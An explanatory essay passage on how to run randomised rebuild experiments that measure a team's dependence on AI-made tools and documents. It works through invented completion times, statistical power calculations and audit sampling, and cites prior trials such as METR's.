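*Plat_Forms 2007* (Prechelt, 2007) describes a contest in which nine teams of three professional programmers each built the same web system within 30 hours, using Java, PHP or Perl. Each team came with its own platform, so a slow result could reflect either the platform or the people. Organisers of a rebuild can avoid this ambiguity by assigning engineers at random.

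One randomised trial has separated inherited help from live help. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), one group of developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. New developers, who were not supposed to use AI, then received one of these versions at random to extend. The code's origin made no significant difference to how long they took or to the quality of their work, and any benefit from AI-assisted code appeared small and very uncertain.

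That result is mildly reassuring for people who must take over code that colleagues wrote with AI. It is less informative about a rebuild, where the team can't see the original code and the AI-made material consists of tools and documents. The data also come from late 2024, before coding agents were common, so a person had worked on all of the code. Many participants didn't finish in one sitting, and for most of them the researchers had to use the participant's own estimate instead of the measured time. A supervised rebuild could keep better records of the time spent.

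Comparing all four combinations in the table of situations would take 32 engineers. Before assigning them to teams, the organisers should measure each engineer's unaided skill and record how much each has used AI, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. They could then draw lots to send one of the four highest scorers to each team, and repeat this for each group of four down the list. Every team should have the same chips and targets. The organisers should set the targets before the draw, much as Becker and colleagues had developers define their tasks before learning whether they could use AI on them.

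Suppose the four teams finish in these invented times:

| Tools | Documents | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made allowed | AI-written allowed | 20 |
| AI-made allowed | Human-written only | 26 |
| Human-made only | AI-written allowed | 33 |
| Human-made only | Human-written only | 39 |

The ratio of completion times is a simple measure of how much the work depends on AI-made material. Comparing the strict team with the documentation-permitted team gives

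$$\frac{39}{20} = \frac{39}{26} \times \frac{26}{20} = 1.5 \times 1.3 = 1.95$$

So the job takes nearly twice as long without AI-made material. Moving from the documentation-permitted version to the tool-permitted version multiplies the time by 1.3, and moving from there to the strict version multiplies it by 1.5.

The fourth team lets organisers check whether those factors stay the same in other conditions, and here they don't. Losing the AI-written documents worsens the team's result by a factor of 1.3 when it has AI-made tools, but only by 39/33, or 1.18, when it has human-made ones. If the difference were real, a likely reason would be that the documents explain current tools and are less useful to people with old ones.

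The ratio for tools also reflects the human work that a snapshot leaves out. A company that had to abandon AI-made tools would lose that work too, so 1.5 is the right figure for that company. It's probably too high as a measure of AI's contribution alone.

If the strict team hasn't finished when the organisers stop it after 60 days, it has no completion time, so they should report a ratio of at least 3. Leaving the team out would make the company look less dependent on AI than it is.

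### What a few teams can show

With one team for each combination, chance could easily produce ratios like these. Anda and colleagues hired four firms to build the same web system from one specification. They checked the developers' qualifications, and the firms used similar tools. The fastest firm took 65 days, the next took 79, and the other two each took more than 81. The slowest therefore needed at least 25% longer than the fastest, for reasons unconnected with AI. Some of the difference was avoidable. One firm had to replace its developer halfway through because he left for a long holiday, and another had developers in different offices working on the project part-time.

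To see how much this matters, let $\sigma$ be the spread (standard deviation) of the logarithm of completion time among teams with identical materials. If there are $n$ teams under each version and the materials make no difference, the ratio of their average times will fall within a factor of

$$e^{1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}$$

of 1 in 95% of cases, taking averages on the logarithmic scale. A value of 0.25 for $\sigma$, which means that teams typically differ from the average by about 25%, seems a reasonable guess. Anda and colleagues rated completion time as the most repeatable of their project measures. Individuals vary far more. In data they reanalysed on a small program that many people had written, the standard deviation of the time taken was about 48% of the average, even among those who all used the language C.

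With $\sigma = 0.25$ and one team per version, it would not be surprising if two teams with identical materials differed by up to a factor of 2, so even the ratio of 1.95 might be luck. With three teams per version, the factor falls to about 1.5, and a ratio of 1.95 would be fairly convincing.

The smaller effect of the documents is much harder to detect. Organisers would need about 15 teams per version, or 240 engineers for two versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.3 at the usual 5% significance level. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a stricter level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would take about 25 teams per version. Adding more engineers to each team wouldn't solve this, because each team gives only one result.

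Studies with far more data have had the same difficulty. In its follow-up experiment on live help, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers returning from its first study, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero effect, and both estimates probably understate the time saved because of who declined to take part. METR also notes that an effect is harder to detect when each developer, instead of each task, is assigned to work with or without AI. Assigning whole teams makes it even harder.

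Counting passes is no better with so few teams. If all three teams pass, the true pass rate could still be as low as 37%, since at that rate all three would pass about 5% of the time.

Small exercises can be more useful than a few large ones if the aim is to find weak spots. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits it takes to find at least one failure. If a share $f$ of the work would fail and the failures are independent, the chance of finding one in $n$ audits is

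$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if the rate is 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The same calculation would apply to rebuilds of single components. A company could pick 17 parts of its stack at random and give two engineers a few days to rebuild each. If the engineers can't rebuild a quarter of the stack, at least one of these attempts will very probably fail. The tests wouldn't show whether the parts work together or how much slower people are without AI-made material. Still, for a company that can afford only one full rebuild, they are probably a better use of the next few weeks than a second one.

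### Conditions to state with any claim

The *Principles and Guidelines* suggest that a well-scoped claim should name the people and the task, the comparison and the period, and say where generalising would need more evidence. For a rebuild, "eight of our engineers rebuilt a small training system in 39 days" is better than "our engineers can work without AI". The organisers should attach a statement covering seven conditions, with details like these invented ones:

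- Live help: barred on supplied machines with no outside network, with screen recordings; reviewers found one breach.
- Cut-off date: May 2021 for all software and documents, with three later papers admitted by name.
- Tools permitted: a published list with versions, including any that AI helped write and any whose origin nobody could establish.
- Documents permitted: a published list, with the author of each document where known and how much of the solution it gives.
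- Search access: keyword search of the permitted documents only.
- The team's prior AI use: five of the eight had used AI daily for two years, and two had used it to maintain the original system.
- Repairs made: the team worked around one compiler fault and replaced one library; nobody repaired the compiler.
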